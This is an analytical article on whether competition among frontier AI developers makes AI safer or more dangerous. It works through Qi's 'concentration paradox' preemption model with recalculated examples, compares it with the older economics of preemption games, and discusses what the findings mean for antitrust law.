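# Does competition among AI developers raise or lower safety? The concentration paradox and antitrust

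## What competition and safety mean in this dispute

Competition among AI developers means rivalry between frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They compete for customers, staff, computing power and the technical lead. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether more competition makes AI systems safer or more dangerous. The answer matters for antitrust law (called competition law outside the United States), which exists to keep companies competing.

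The usual presumption favours competition. A firm with rivals has to offer lower prices or better products, or it loses customers, and the same holds in the AI market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), down from $10 for the previous version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later at the same price, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If safety were a product feature like any other, competition should improve it too.

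That inference holds only if buyers can tell a safe system from an unsafe one and are the people who get hurt when it fails. With AI, often neither is true. Safety work also takes time, and rivalry gives developers less of it. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gave the name "concentration paradox" to the claim that each additional developer makes early release more attractive and so leaves society worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a related result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where a more fragmented industry moves resources from safety to speed in their model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), however, find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can either cause a rush to deploy or lead firms to delay so they can learn from a rival's experiments.

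### The basic terms

A safety externality is harm from an AI system that falls on people other than its developer and that the developer does not pay for. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates the general idea with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. Similarly, an AI model that helps a thief break into a bank harms the bank, even though the thief, who is the developer's customer, is satisfied.

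First-mover advantage is the extra market share or profit that a firm gets by releasing a product, or reaching a capability, before its rivals. If an office builds its internal tools around the first good model, a slightly better one three months later may not be worth the trouble of switching. The size of this advantage in AI is an open question. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers also have advantages, because they can copy the leader's research and know more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, judge first-mover advantages in this market to be high, but only for firms that keep spending heavily on deployment, marketing and distribution. The size of the advantage matters for safety because firms have little reason to cut testing to release sooner if they gain little by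 being first.

Preemption means releasing earlier than one otherwise would to get ahead of a rival. For example, a developer that wants to test until June but expects a competitor to launch in May releases in April. The competitor, if it expects an April release, can launch even earlier.

Welfare is the total value of AI to everyone minus the total harm. Suppose an early release earns its developer 10, is worth 30 to its users and does 60 of damage to outsiders. Everyone party to the sale is happy and welfare has fallen by 20. (Models differ in what they count as value and harm, so "welfare falls" in one paper is not always the same claim as in another.)

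Concentration is the degree to which a few firms dominate a market. A market in which three developers make 90 percent of sales is concentrated, for example. Vipra and Korinek expect frontier AI to tend towards concentration, because training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs very little. But a concentrated market can still be fiercely competitive, because concentration describes only how the market is divided among firms.

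### Three things "more competition" can mean

People who argue about competition and safety often mean different things by "more competition." They may mean more firms, firms that are closer together in capability, or a larger reward for being first, which makes the same firms compete harder even if the gaps in capability between them stay the same.

A merger can reduce the number of firms and still put more pressure on the leader. Suppose three developers have capability scores of 100, 90 and 85, and the two behind merge, pool their researchers and chips, and reach 98. There are now two firms instead of three, so by that measure competition has fallen. But the leader's margin has shrunk from 10 points to 2, and its managers will feel more pressure than before. Now suppose the firms stay as they are, but a new rule lets customers carry their data and stored instructions from one developer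 to another. The share of the market that goes to whoever releases first might drop from 80 percent to 55. A competition authority would say the rule increases competition, yet it weakens the motive to rush.

The gap in capability between the top firms tends to shrink as the number of firms grows. If each firm's capability were drawn at random, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best and second-best of n firms would be 1/(n+1), which is a third of the scale with two firms and a sixth with five. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper about a proposed pledge by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profits, uses a model in which the top two firms are more often close when there are more firms, and firms that are close spend less on safety. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that the further ahead the leading firm is, the less reason it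 has to trade safety for speed.

A new entrant does not necessarily make the race at the front closer. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Thinking Machines, a newer American developer, appeared on the index in July 2026 with a best score of 150, when the top model scored above 162. Meanwhile, the gap between the leading companies has narrowed without newcomers playing a part. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's best model was about 5 points ahead of the nearest model from any other company. In June 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were less than one point apart.

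### Three kinds of safety

"Safety" needs the same treatment, because market pressure acts very differently on different harms.

The ordinary case for competition is strongest when customers notice the defect, as when a coding assistant deletes the wrong files or a customer-service bot invents a refund policy. Askell and colleagues explain that buyers who know about a danger pay less or go elsewhere, the company's reputation suffers, and lawsuits and regulation may follow. These mechanisms depend on information about the danger, but most buyers cannot inspect an AI system, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software.

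Customers may not mind harm to third parties, and may even cause it. Safeguards against such harm can also irritate paying customers. A model that refuses to discuss malicious software protects strangers but annoys a security engineer with a legitimate question. TecAdmin reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 percent fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor. If all the blocks it removed were mistaken, no protection was lost. But customers see every wrongful refusal and rarely see the attacks that refusals prevent, so sales pressure mostly favors fewer refusals.

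Another risk is a disaster that ends the benefits of AI for society and for every firm, including the developers. Self-interest gives developers only part of the reason they should have to prevent it. Suppose a disaster would destroy 1,000 units of value, of which 20 are the future profit of a single developer. If that developer considers only its own profit, it counts a loss of 20 rather than 1,000. If four developers split the same profit equally, each has only 5 to lose, but any one of them can cause the disaster. A firm may also reason that if it holds back, a less careful rival will take the risk anyway, so its caution would not make anyone safer.

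So a finding that competition makes chatbots more reliable doesn't show whether it makes disaster more or less likely, and a model of disaster is of little use to a company buying accounting software. Much of the disagreement in this field is between people looking at different harms.

### How the worry took shape

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, carefully set out an early version of the concern in 2019. Responsible development takes money and, above all, time. A company that spends both while its rivals do not may lose its lead, so companies that would all prefer a safer industry can end up in a less safe one. Economists call this a collective action problem. The three named five conditions that make cooperation easier: trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperating, little to lose if others cheat, little to gain from cheating, and large shared losses if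 everybody cheats. Their argument requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage, which they acknowledged might not exist in AI. They also treated companies as if they cared only about profit, though they did not believe this. They doubted that the race had a finishing line and thought it might be a perpetual struggle to stay ahead. Some formal models already existed, and Qi traces them back to a 2016 paper by Armstrong and colleagues on a "race to the precipice". In 2023 Vipra and Korinek brought the issue into competition policy. They wrote that concentration might let producers take better account of safety risks, but that it could also spread one model's weaknesses through the whole economy.

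### The frontier market in late 2026

Three companies have alternated in first place on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no model since has led for as long as 100 days.

Those figures are for models, and a developer that replaces its own leading model keeps the lead. In the table that Epoch compiled from its data of 1 September 2026, the lead passed from one developer to another nine times between March 2023 and June 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The median stay in the lead was twelve weeks for developers, longer than the seven-week figure for models. OpenAI led for about 86 percent of the days.

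Some of these changes are also very small. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a new lead, even if the difference is well inside the margin of error. The ninth change is an example. In the September table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 162.5 to 161.7, but in an earlier edition GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0.

By November 2026, which developer led depended on the test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to top the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. On Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, Gemini 4 Carbon was first, a Meta model fourth and Fable 5.2 seventh in the week to 22 November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues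 (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test of high-value professional work. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, calls the frontier "a two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI, and rates them level on model capability. Their revenues are also close, at yearly rates of about $81 billion and $70 billion by his figures, but Google's test results make it hard to leave Google out.

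Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year.

In Epoch's September data, the best models from Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek scored five to seven points below the top model, a lag of roughly four to six months at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January, a gap of 8 points. Later data fit that estimate, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 scoring 157 in July, a level that OpenAI had passed in March. This lag limits what a small group of careful leaders could achieve for safety. If three companies hold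 back a dangerous capability, others may publish it a few months after the leaders first reached it.

### Where antitrust law comes in

Antitrust bears on the question in two ways, the first of which is through the number of firms. Competition authorities decide whether two developers may merge and whether a dominant one is shutting out newcomers, and they normally start by assuming that more independent rivals are better. If the concentration paradox is right, that assumption is wrong for frontier AI, or at least acting on it reduces safety somewhat.

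The other is agreements between rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The heads of several competing firms voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to build the necessary tools. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which recounts these events, examines when profit-seeking firms could keep to a safe pace without being required to by a government. A promise between competitors to hold back their products is, on its face, the kind of agreement that raises antitrust concerns.

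A person's view on one of these points doesn't determine their view on the other. Someone might think that five developers are no more dangerous than two and still want all five to slow down together. Someone else might accept that fewer developers would be safer but not trust any of them to make private agreements.

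## The preemption model: why more firms release earlier

In Qi's model, a developer weighs the advantage of releasing first against the better product that longer development brings, and the balance shifts as more companies enter. Qi posted the preprint on 31 March 2026 with the note "Preliminary and incomplete", and some of its steps are rough. But the central example is simple enough to recompute, and its three main release times are correct.

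### What the model assumes

Two firms start work at the same time, and each decides only when to release its AI model. The AI model's quality, q(t), depends only on t, the time the firm has spent developing it, so luck plays no part. Quality rises quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a ceiling. Qi's reason is that more training and more red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) reliably improve an AI model, with diminishing returns.

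A released AI model of quality q does harm h(q) to society. The harm falls as quality rises, fastest at first, and reaches zero at maximum quality. This assumption rules out a product that is better for its buyers but more dangerous to everyone else, although such products can exist in real life.

The first firm to release gets a share α of the market, somewhere between a half and all of it. The second gets the rest, 1 − α, and firms that release at the same time get half each. Being first hardly matters when α is close to a half, and matters more as α approaches 1. Qi attributes the advantage to software developers who build on the first product, the cost of switching, and reputation.

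A firm's profit is then

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × market share

where v(q) is what a product of quality q is worth to consumers and r is the discount rate, which measures how much less a later profit is worth than an immediate one. With r = 0.1, a profit one unit of time away is worth about 90 percent of the same profit today. Waiting therefore shrinks the first factor and raises the second, and it may cost the firm part of the third if a rival gets in ahead. Harm appears nowhere in the formula. Firms in this model pay no attention to safety as such, and produce it only because it comes along with quality.

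In the preprint's example, quality is q = 1 − e^(−t), so it starts at 0 and closes about 63 percent of the remaining gap to its limit of 1 in each unit of time. Value equals quality, harm is (1 − q)², the first firm gets 70 percent of the market, and r is 0.1. Qi chose these values to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. The unit of time has no fixed length, but treating it as a year makes the results easier to picture.

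### One firm alone

A firm without rivals has the whole market whenever it releases, so it only has to weigh quality against delay. It should keep developing for as long as the value of its product grows by more than the discount rate, and release when the two are equal. In the example this means solving

e^(−t) / (1 − e^(−t)) = 0.1

which gives e^(−t) = 1/11 and a release time of 2.40. If the unit is a year, the firm develops for about two years and five months. By then quality has reached 0.91 and harm has fallen to less than 0.01. The firm's profit is 0.715, the most that anyone can earn in this market.

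### Two rivals

Now suppose two firms both plan to release at 2.40. Each expects half the market and a profit of 0.36. But a firm that releases one day sooner loses almost nothing in quality and gets 70 percent of the market, for a profit of 0.50, while its rival gets 0.21. The rival can work this out too, so it plans to release a day before that, and the planned dates keep moving earlier.

They do not move all the way to zero, because the firm that releases second still earns something. Once the first firm has released, the second has nobody left to race, so it can develop until 2.40, as a lone firm would, and sell an excellent product to its 30 percent of the market. That earns it 0.215 (30 percent of 0.715), however early the first firm released.

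Going first earns 0.40 at time 1 and 0.26 at time 0.5, both more than the 0.215 from following. At time 0.3 it earns only 0.18 because the product is still poor, so a firm would rather let its rival go first. Leading and following earn the same at about time 0.38, which Qi calls the preemption time. Neither firm wants to release first before then, but afterward each wants to release just ahead of the other, so the first release comes at that time.

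In the model, competition cuts development time from two years and five months to less than five months. Quality at release falls from 0.91 to 0.32, and harm rises from less than 0.01 to 0.46.

The firms are also worse off, since each makes 0.215 when both would have made 0.36 by waiting. The winner has 70 percent of the market, but its product is so poor that it earns no more than it would have with 30 percent at 2.40. Each firm would wait if it could rely on the other to do the same.

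(The preprint's Proposition 2 has both firms releasing at 0.38. The calculation behind it supports only the first of these releases, because it assumes that the second firm waits until 2.40, and this matters for any total of the harm done.)

A small advantage for the leader is also enough to start the race. Recomputing the example with other values of α shows that a leader's share of 55 percent brings the first release forward from 2.40 to 1.05. A share of 60 percent brings it forward to 0.72, and a share of 90 percent to 0.08.

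### The best date for society

To find the socially optimal date, Qi imagines a planner who chooses the release times and counts both the value to users and the harm. The planner gives each firm half the market, so nobody gains by being first. For each release the planner maximizes

e^(−rt) × [v(q(t))/2 − λ × h(q(t))]

where λ (lambda) is the weight on harm. With λ = 1 the best date is 2.64, only a little after the 2.40 that a lone firm would choose for selfish reasons. Proposition 3 states the general result that rivals release before the social optimum. The gap widens as the first-mover advantage grows, because rivals then release sooner. It also widens as the weight on harm grows, because the planner then wants to wait longer while the firms, who ignore harm, do not change their plans.

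Qi divides society's loss from the race into two parts. The externality is the loss that would remain if both firms ignored the harm they do but released at the date a lone firm would choose. Preemption causes the rest. In the example, welfare is 0.705 at the optimum, 0.702 if both firms release at the lone firm's date of 2.40, and −0.587 if both release at 0.38. The externality therefore lowers welfare by 0.003, and preemption lowers it by a further 1.290. Nearly all of the loss comes from racing, and a lone firm with no concern for safety does almost as well as a perfect planner.

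Extra harm accounts for about 0.88 of the 1.290 in welfare lost to preemption, so the small figure for the externality does not mean that harm to outsiders is a small part of the problem. The other 0.41 or so is value that users lose because they get a worse product, and it would be lost even if AI were completely harmless. These two figures come from splitting up the preprint's welfare formula.

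The lone firm does so well because of the assumption that a better product is also a safer one, so a firm that wants a good product to sell also makes it safe. Making harm ten times as important in the example moves the social optimum only to 3.29, and the externality still accounts for less than 1 percent of the loss. The result would be very different for a monopolist whose customers wanted something dangerous.

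### Adding more firms

With more than two firms, the leader still gets α. The others divide the rest equally, so with N firms each follower gets (1 − α)/(N − 1). In the example, a follower's share falls from 30 percent with two firms to 15 percent with three, 10 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five.

The leader's share stays at 70 percent when a third firm enters, so the reward for winning doesn't change. But losing becomes worse, which makes firms willing to accept a poorer product in order to be first.

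The first release comes when

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) = (1 − α) / (α(N − 1)) × 0.715

The left side is what the whole market would pay for the product at time t, discounted to the start. The right side is a fraction of the highest profit a lone firm could make. With two firms the fraction is 43 percent, so a firm is ready to lead once the discounted value of its product reaches 43 percent of that profit. The fraction falls to 21 percent with three firms, 14 percent with four, and 11 percent with five.

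| Firms | Each follower's share | First release | In days, if one unit is a year | Quality at release | Harm per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2.40 | 875 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.38 | 140 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.17 | 62 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.11 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 7.5% | 0.08 | 29 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The preprint gives the release times for one and two firms. The other results in the table are calculated from its formulas, because Qi gives no numbers for larger markets.

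Proposition 9 puts the pattern in general terms, in three parts. As the number of firms N increases:

- the equilibrium release time gets strictly earlier;
- the gap between that time and the social optimum gets strictly larger;
- each additional firm brings the release forward by less than the one before.

The proof follows the reasoning above. An extra firm lowers the payoff from following but does not change the payoff from leading, so the two payoffs become equal sooner. The followers split a fixed remainder, so each new follower reduces the others' shares by less than the previous one did.

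Under Corollary 10, the concentration paradox, market concentration in AI development reduces the pressure to release prematurely and improves safety, holding other factors constant. In particular, total welfare is higher with two firms than with more, because two firms release later and at higher quality.

The corollary is less well supported than the proposition. Qi writes out total welfare only for two firms and infers welfare with more firms from the release dates. Qi doesn't specify whether five poor AI models do five times the harm of one or whether the harm depends on how many people use them, which one would need to know to calculate welfare for five firms.

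The condition "holding other factors constant" is also important, because the formula depends on the leader's share as well as the number of firms. If a third firm enters and the leader's share drops from 70 to 54 percent, the first release stays at 0.38. If the share drops below 54 percent, the release comes later than it did with two firms.

The third part of the proposition deserves more attention than the preprint gives it. By far the largest change in the table comes from adding a second firm, which brings the first release forward by about 2 units. The third firm brings it forward by 0.21, the fourth by 0.06 and the fifth by 0.03. Harm per release rises by 0.25 with the third firm, but by only 0.09 with the fourth and 0.05 with the fifth. Where three companies already take turns in the lead, this mechanism has already done most of the damage it can. The model therefore gives a strong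 reason to worry about going from one developer to two or three, but a much weaker reason to keep out a fourth or fifth.

### The conflict with antitrust

Qi applies the result to competition policy. The right number of firms would balance the ordinary efficiency gains from competition against the losses from earlier release, which are largest where the first-mover advantage is strong and the possible harm is serious. Qi does not give that number and lists the best market structure among the questions for further research.

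The model could not supply that number, because it contains only one side of the balance. It has no prices. Welfare counts what a product is worth to its users whether they pay a little for it or a lot, so the most familiar benefit of competition never enters the calculation. An additional competitor cannot lead anyone to a better idea either, since quality depends on development time and nothing else. With those benefits left out, a new firm can only do damage. The paradox therefore identifies a cost of adding developers, and an authority that accepted every assumption would still need to know how that cost compares with what customers gain. (It might also prefer another remedy, since a legal minimum standard can bring two rivals to the social optimum in the same model.)

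### Where the model comes from

The core of the argument comes from *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), which studied firms deciding when to adopt an invention. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) sets out the basic version, in which adoption gets cheaper over time but the first firm to adopt earns higher profits until its rival follows. Each firm would like to adopt first at the date that suits it best, but its rival would then adopt just before it. The first adoption therefore moves earlier until leading and following are equally profitable. The second firm adopts later, at its own best date. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) describes the outcome as entry so early that it eliminates the leader's entire gain from being first.

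Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from getting ahead is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date, and neither has a reason to move sooner. This outcome is missing from Qi's AI version of the model, where any advantage, even 51 percent against 49, starts the race.

Letting the product improve while a firm waits is not new either. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) did so for two firms in *Better Late Than Early* and found that the race is only one of two possible outcomes. In the other, which they call a maturation equilibrium, one firm enters early with a basic product while its rival keeps developing, releases a better one and makes more money. This happens in their example when customers differ enough in how much they care about quality. It cannot happen in Qi's version, where the second firm's share stays at 30 percent even if its product is almost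 three times as good.

Qi adds the harm to outsiders, a social optimum that accounts for it, and a comparison of policies for reaching that optimum. In the preprint, Qi claims that no earlier economic model covered when competing firms release AI. Choi and colleagues published a model of AI deployment timing about five weeks later.

This older work gives the least support to the result for more than two firms. Fudenberg and Tirole warned that their finding of equal payoffs for two firms does not generally carry over to markets with more firms. *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2013) finds that when firms enter a market and compete on quantity, having more than two competitors does not bring the first entry forward. *Investment in oligopoly under uncertainty* (Bouis, Huisman and Kort, 2009) finds that the first investment comes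 later with three firms than with two, though still earlier than with one.

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) explain how this can happen. Three firms race for second place as well as for first. If second place is much better than third, the second firm moves early, and the first has the market to itself for only a short time. Being first is then worth less, so firms have less reason to hurry. The followers in Qi's model don't race for second place, because they all get the same share whatever order they release in.

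## Assumptions on which the paradox depends

The effect of adding firms comes entirely from the rule for dividing the market, which also removes the race for second place. Under another plausible rule, the effect disappears.

### How the market is divided

Qi fixes the leader's share at α however many rivals it has. Suppose instead that the first firm always gets k times as much as each follower. If a follower's share is s, the leader has ks and the N − 1 followers have (N − 1)s between them. Together they make up the whole market, so

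s = 1/(k + N − 1)

and the leader's share is k/(k + N − 1). Both shares shrink as firms enter, but a follower's share divided by the leader's is 1/k for every N. Leading and following are then equally profitable when

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) = (1/k) × 0.715

The release time no longer depends on the number of firms, N, because each entrant reduces the leader's share and each rival's share in the same proportion. If two firms split the market 70/30, the ratio of the leader's share to a rival's, k, is 7/3. The leader's share falls to 54 percent with three firms and 37 percent with five, but the first release stays at 0.38.

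The better rule depends on where later entrants get their customers. A fixed α suits a market with strong lock-in. If 70 percent of buyers have built their software around the first product and won't switch, later firms can only compete for the other 30 percent. The proportional rule suits a market where a new entrant draws customers from every firm, including the leader.

Real markets probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose 40 percent of buyers stay with the first firm to release, and all the firms, including that one, share the rest equally. With two firms, the first again gets 70 percent of the market and the second gets 30 percent. The table compares first release times under the three rules, recalculated from the preprint's example.

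| Firms | Leader keeps 70% | 40% locked in, rest shared equally | Leader gets 7/3 of each follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

With partial lock-in the paradox still holds, but the third firm speeds up the race only about half as much. The effect can also reverse. If a third firm enters and the shares become 50, 25 and 25 percent, the first release comes later, at 0.47 instead of 0.38.

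Qi lets α vary in an extension where a slower developer can publish its model openly. Doing so earns the developer no direct revenue but reduces the first-mover advantage in all later releases. Qi argues that the leader would respond by rushing to profit before this happens, and calls the overall effect on welfare ambiguous. Qi doesn't quantify this argument. But in the extension a rival's actions can change the leader's share, and the corollary about market concentration omits this possibility.

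### Who releases early

If both firms released at 0.38, as in Proposition 2, each would earn 0.153, half the market's total value at that date. A firm that let its rival release first would earn 0.215, 40 percent more, so neither firm would choose to release at the same time as the other.

The preprint's own Lemma 1 rules out a shared early date, at least for firms that don't choose at random. Qi has the slower firm wait in a later extension to firms of unequal speed. Qi mentions random choice in the appendix as a way to handle ties but doesn't work it out.

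Launches take preparation, so two firms that have each committed to a date may release simultaneously. Economists call this a coordination failure, because each firm would regret the result. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) exclude it by assuming that when two firms try to move at the same instant, a lottery picks one, and the other sees this and can decide again. Such accidents surely happen in practice, but they are a poor basis for a general measure of the harm from competition.

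With the correction, the second firm waits until 2.40, and Qi's formula gives welfare of about +0.06 instead of −0.59. This figure and the other welfare figures below for a waiting follower are recalculations. The formula assigns each release half the market, although the leader has 70 percent of it. Weighting each product's value by its actual share gives −0.02. Either way, the loss compared with the social optimum of 0.705 is only a little over half of what the preprint reports.

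The first release is as early and as harmful as before, and nearly all the harm comes from that system. The correction therefore does not reduce a risk that a single bad release can set off.

Assuming that the follower behaves sensibly does undo one of the preprint's predictions. Qi expects rivals to release together, and cites four frontier models that came out between 17 and 24 November 2025. With a sensible follower, the two-firm model puts the releases two units of time apart, which is two years if a unit is a year, so a cluster of launches counts against the model.

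### What the welfare measure leaves out

Extending the welfare formula beyond two firms requires an assumption about how much harm a third system does. It might do its full harm however few people use it, if one criminal with one bad model is enough to cause that harm, or the harm might grow with the number of users.

If the first assumption holds, value is weighted by market share, and all the followers wait until 2.40, then with α fixed at 70 percent, welfare falls from −0.02 with two firms to −0.39 with three, −0.53 with four and −0.60 with five. So the corollary's conclusion holds in this example, even though its proof doesn't establish it.

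Under the proportional rule, the same calculation gives −0.02, +0.04, +0.07 and +0.09. Welfare rises with each entrant because the first release is no worse than before and more people end up with the later, better products. If harm depends on the number of users, all these levels change, but welfare still falls under the fixed share and rises under the proportional rule. Whether another competitor hurts or helps society therefore depends on how the model assigns market shares, a choice the preprint covers in one sentence.

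The model has no prices, so a new firm cannot undercut the others and attract people who found AI too expensive. In the model, a hospital also cannot get a system that suits it better than the leader's.

With α fixed, those benefits would have to be at least 0.37 to make up for the welfare lost by adding a third firm. That is about half of 0.715, the most the whole market can be worth to its users, so cheaper subscriptions are unlikely to be enough. Adding a fifth firm lowers welfare by 0.07, about a tenth of that maximum, and a moderate fall in prices could make up for it.

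Including some of the factors the model omits would strengthen the case against competition, though. A cheaper product attracts more users, and if it is unsafe it may also do more harm to outsiders. The model also treats development as free, so it counts no loss to society when a fifth firm spends billions repeating what four others have done. *The timing and location of entry in growing markets* (Bollinger, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a race can waste when entry has a cost. In its model, two firms choose when to enter a growing market and where to locate in it. The threat of preemption makes them enter too early, and in one example they waste 237 times as much surplus as they would if each committed to an entry date in advance.

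### Whether more time means less harm

The paradox also assumes that a better product is safer. Harm might instead grow with ability, for example in a system that finds software flaws and is as useful to attackers as to defenders. If harm is q² rather than (1 − q)², the hurried release at time 0.38 does harm of 0.10, and the lone firm's more polished release at time 2.40 does harm of 0.83. Concentration still delays release in that case, but the released product is far more dangerous.

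Testing a finished system makes it safer without making it more capable, which suggests reading the paradox as a claim about the time between the end of training and release. The premise that extra time adds safety but not capability is a fair approximation if rivalry shortens this period, but it fails if a firm with fewer rivals would use the extra time to train a larger system. The model doesn't include this difference because each firm chooses only one date.

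In the main model, firms also learn nothing from releasing a system or from watching what happens to a rival's system. Qi relaxes part of this assumption in an extension on staged release. A firm can release to a fraction b of the market, which scales both its sales and the harm by b. The release also gives the firm a signal about the true risk, and a wider release gives a more informative signal. The best plan is to start narrow, which is more valuable when the possible harm is more uncertain.

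Under these assumptions, an early release is not necessarily reckless. Releasing to a tenth of the market at 0.38 causes harm of about 0.05, compared with 0.46 for a full release at that date, and what the firm learns may make the later full release safer than months of private testing would.

Qi answers that competition shortens the narrow stage, because a firm that turns buyers away may lose them to a rival. This is reasonable, but the proposition behind it has only a sketched proof. The proposition also links shorter stages to a larger first-mover advantage and doesn't show that adding firms shortens them.

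### Races with more than two firms

In most of the older models, adding a third firm doesn't make the first entry happen earlier. Bollinger and colleagues note that adding more firms may delay it, according to a 2013 result by Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler.

A numerical example from Bouis and colleagues shows the size of the effect. Demand for a new product grows unevenly, and each firm waits to enter until demand reaches a certain level. By their formulas, a lone firm waits until demand reaches 2.21. With one rival, the first firm enters at 1.40 to avoid being beaten. With two rivals it enters slightly later, at 1.51, and with three at 1.47.

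The delay occurs because the second firm enters earlier when there is a third firm in the race. It enters when demand reaches 4.55 instead of 6.71, which shortens the leader's time alone in the market.

As more firms are added, the first entry keeps alternating between earlier and later, by smaller and smaller amounts. Bouis and colleagues remark that a policymaker who wants an early start should hope for an even number of competitors, though with many firms the difference almost vanishes. The largest change comes from adding a second firm, as it does in Qi's model. Beyond two firms the models differ, because Qi's first release keeps getting earlier.

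An exception arises when two firms in the market each earn almost as much as one firm alone would. Firms then care little about being first but want to avoid being third. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) give an example in which a lone firm earns 440 per period, each of two firms earns 300, and each of three earns 150. The first two then enter together. If each of two firms earns 240 instead, they enter at different times. Bouis and colleagues point out that when the first two enter together, the first entry can come earlier with three firms than with two. This also offers another explanation for clustered AI launches, in which firms are trying to avoid being last and care little about being first.

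Adding a race for second place to Qi's model does not produce the same delay. If three firms get 70, 20 and 10 percent in order of release, the first release comes at 0.11, even earlier than the 0.17 in Qi's version, because the followers now do worse while the leader does just as well. The race between the followers also brings the second release forward to 0.47, and the third firm waits until 2.40.

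In Qi's model, the leader gets 70 percent of the market whether the next firm arrives after a day or after two years. In the older models, the leader earns high profits only until a second firm arrives. This difference matters for AI because leads usually last only weeks. If buyers commit during those weeks and stay for years, Qi's model is more accurate. If they switch when a better AI system appears, having many competitors makes the lead less valuable and weakens the incentive to race.

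The older results don't fully apply to AI developers either. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) assume that a firm's earnings before it enters don't depend on how many rivals have already entered, and they need this assumption to predict a single outcome. But AI developers already sell earlier models, and they lose customers for those models when a rival launches.

These games also assume that firms are identical, but frontier developers differ. Qi's extension to unequal speeds concludes that the faster firm races harder because the slower one cannot credibly release first. That should instead make the faster firm race less. If the rival develops half as fast in the example, it isn't willing to release first until 0.62, so the faster firm can wait until then without being beaten to release, instead of releasing at 0.38.

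In a preemption game between two unequal firms, the more efficient firm moves first. *Inefficient Entry Order in Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2012) gives an example with three firms in which this order is reversed. A third developer could therefore change who releases first as well as when, and the first to release might not be the one best able to build a good system.

### When the paradox holds

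An extra developer brings the first release forward if it reduces the payoff of following by a larger proportion than the payoff of leading. This is likely when early customers are locked in and even a brief lead secures them, but unlikely when buyers switch easily or the entrant mostly takes business from the leader.

The earlier release is less safe only if firms would have used the extra time to make the system safer and could not get the same protection from a narrow first release. Society is worse off only if the added harm exceeds what users gain from lower prices and more choice.

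The claim that two rivals release earlier than a lone firm assumes less. It requires an advantage to being first and rivals close enough in speed to threaten each other. It holds in Qi's model and in the older models with more firms. The paradox therefore better supports a warning about any close rival than a rule for how many rivals there should be.

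## More firms, less spent on safety: models of the race to be first

Qi's firms ignore safety and choose only a release date. In another group of models, firms choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the first to finish takes all or most of the prize. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out the best known model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report later published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Two models from 2026 add limited resources and a longer race.

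### Giving up safety to win

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes as how quickly the team could develop AI without precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

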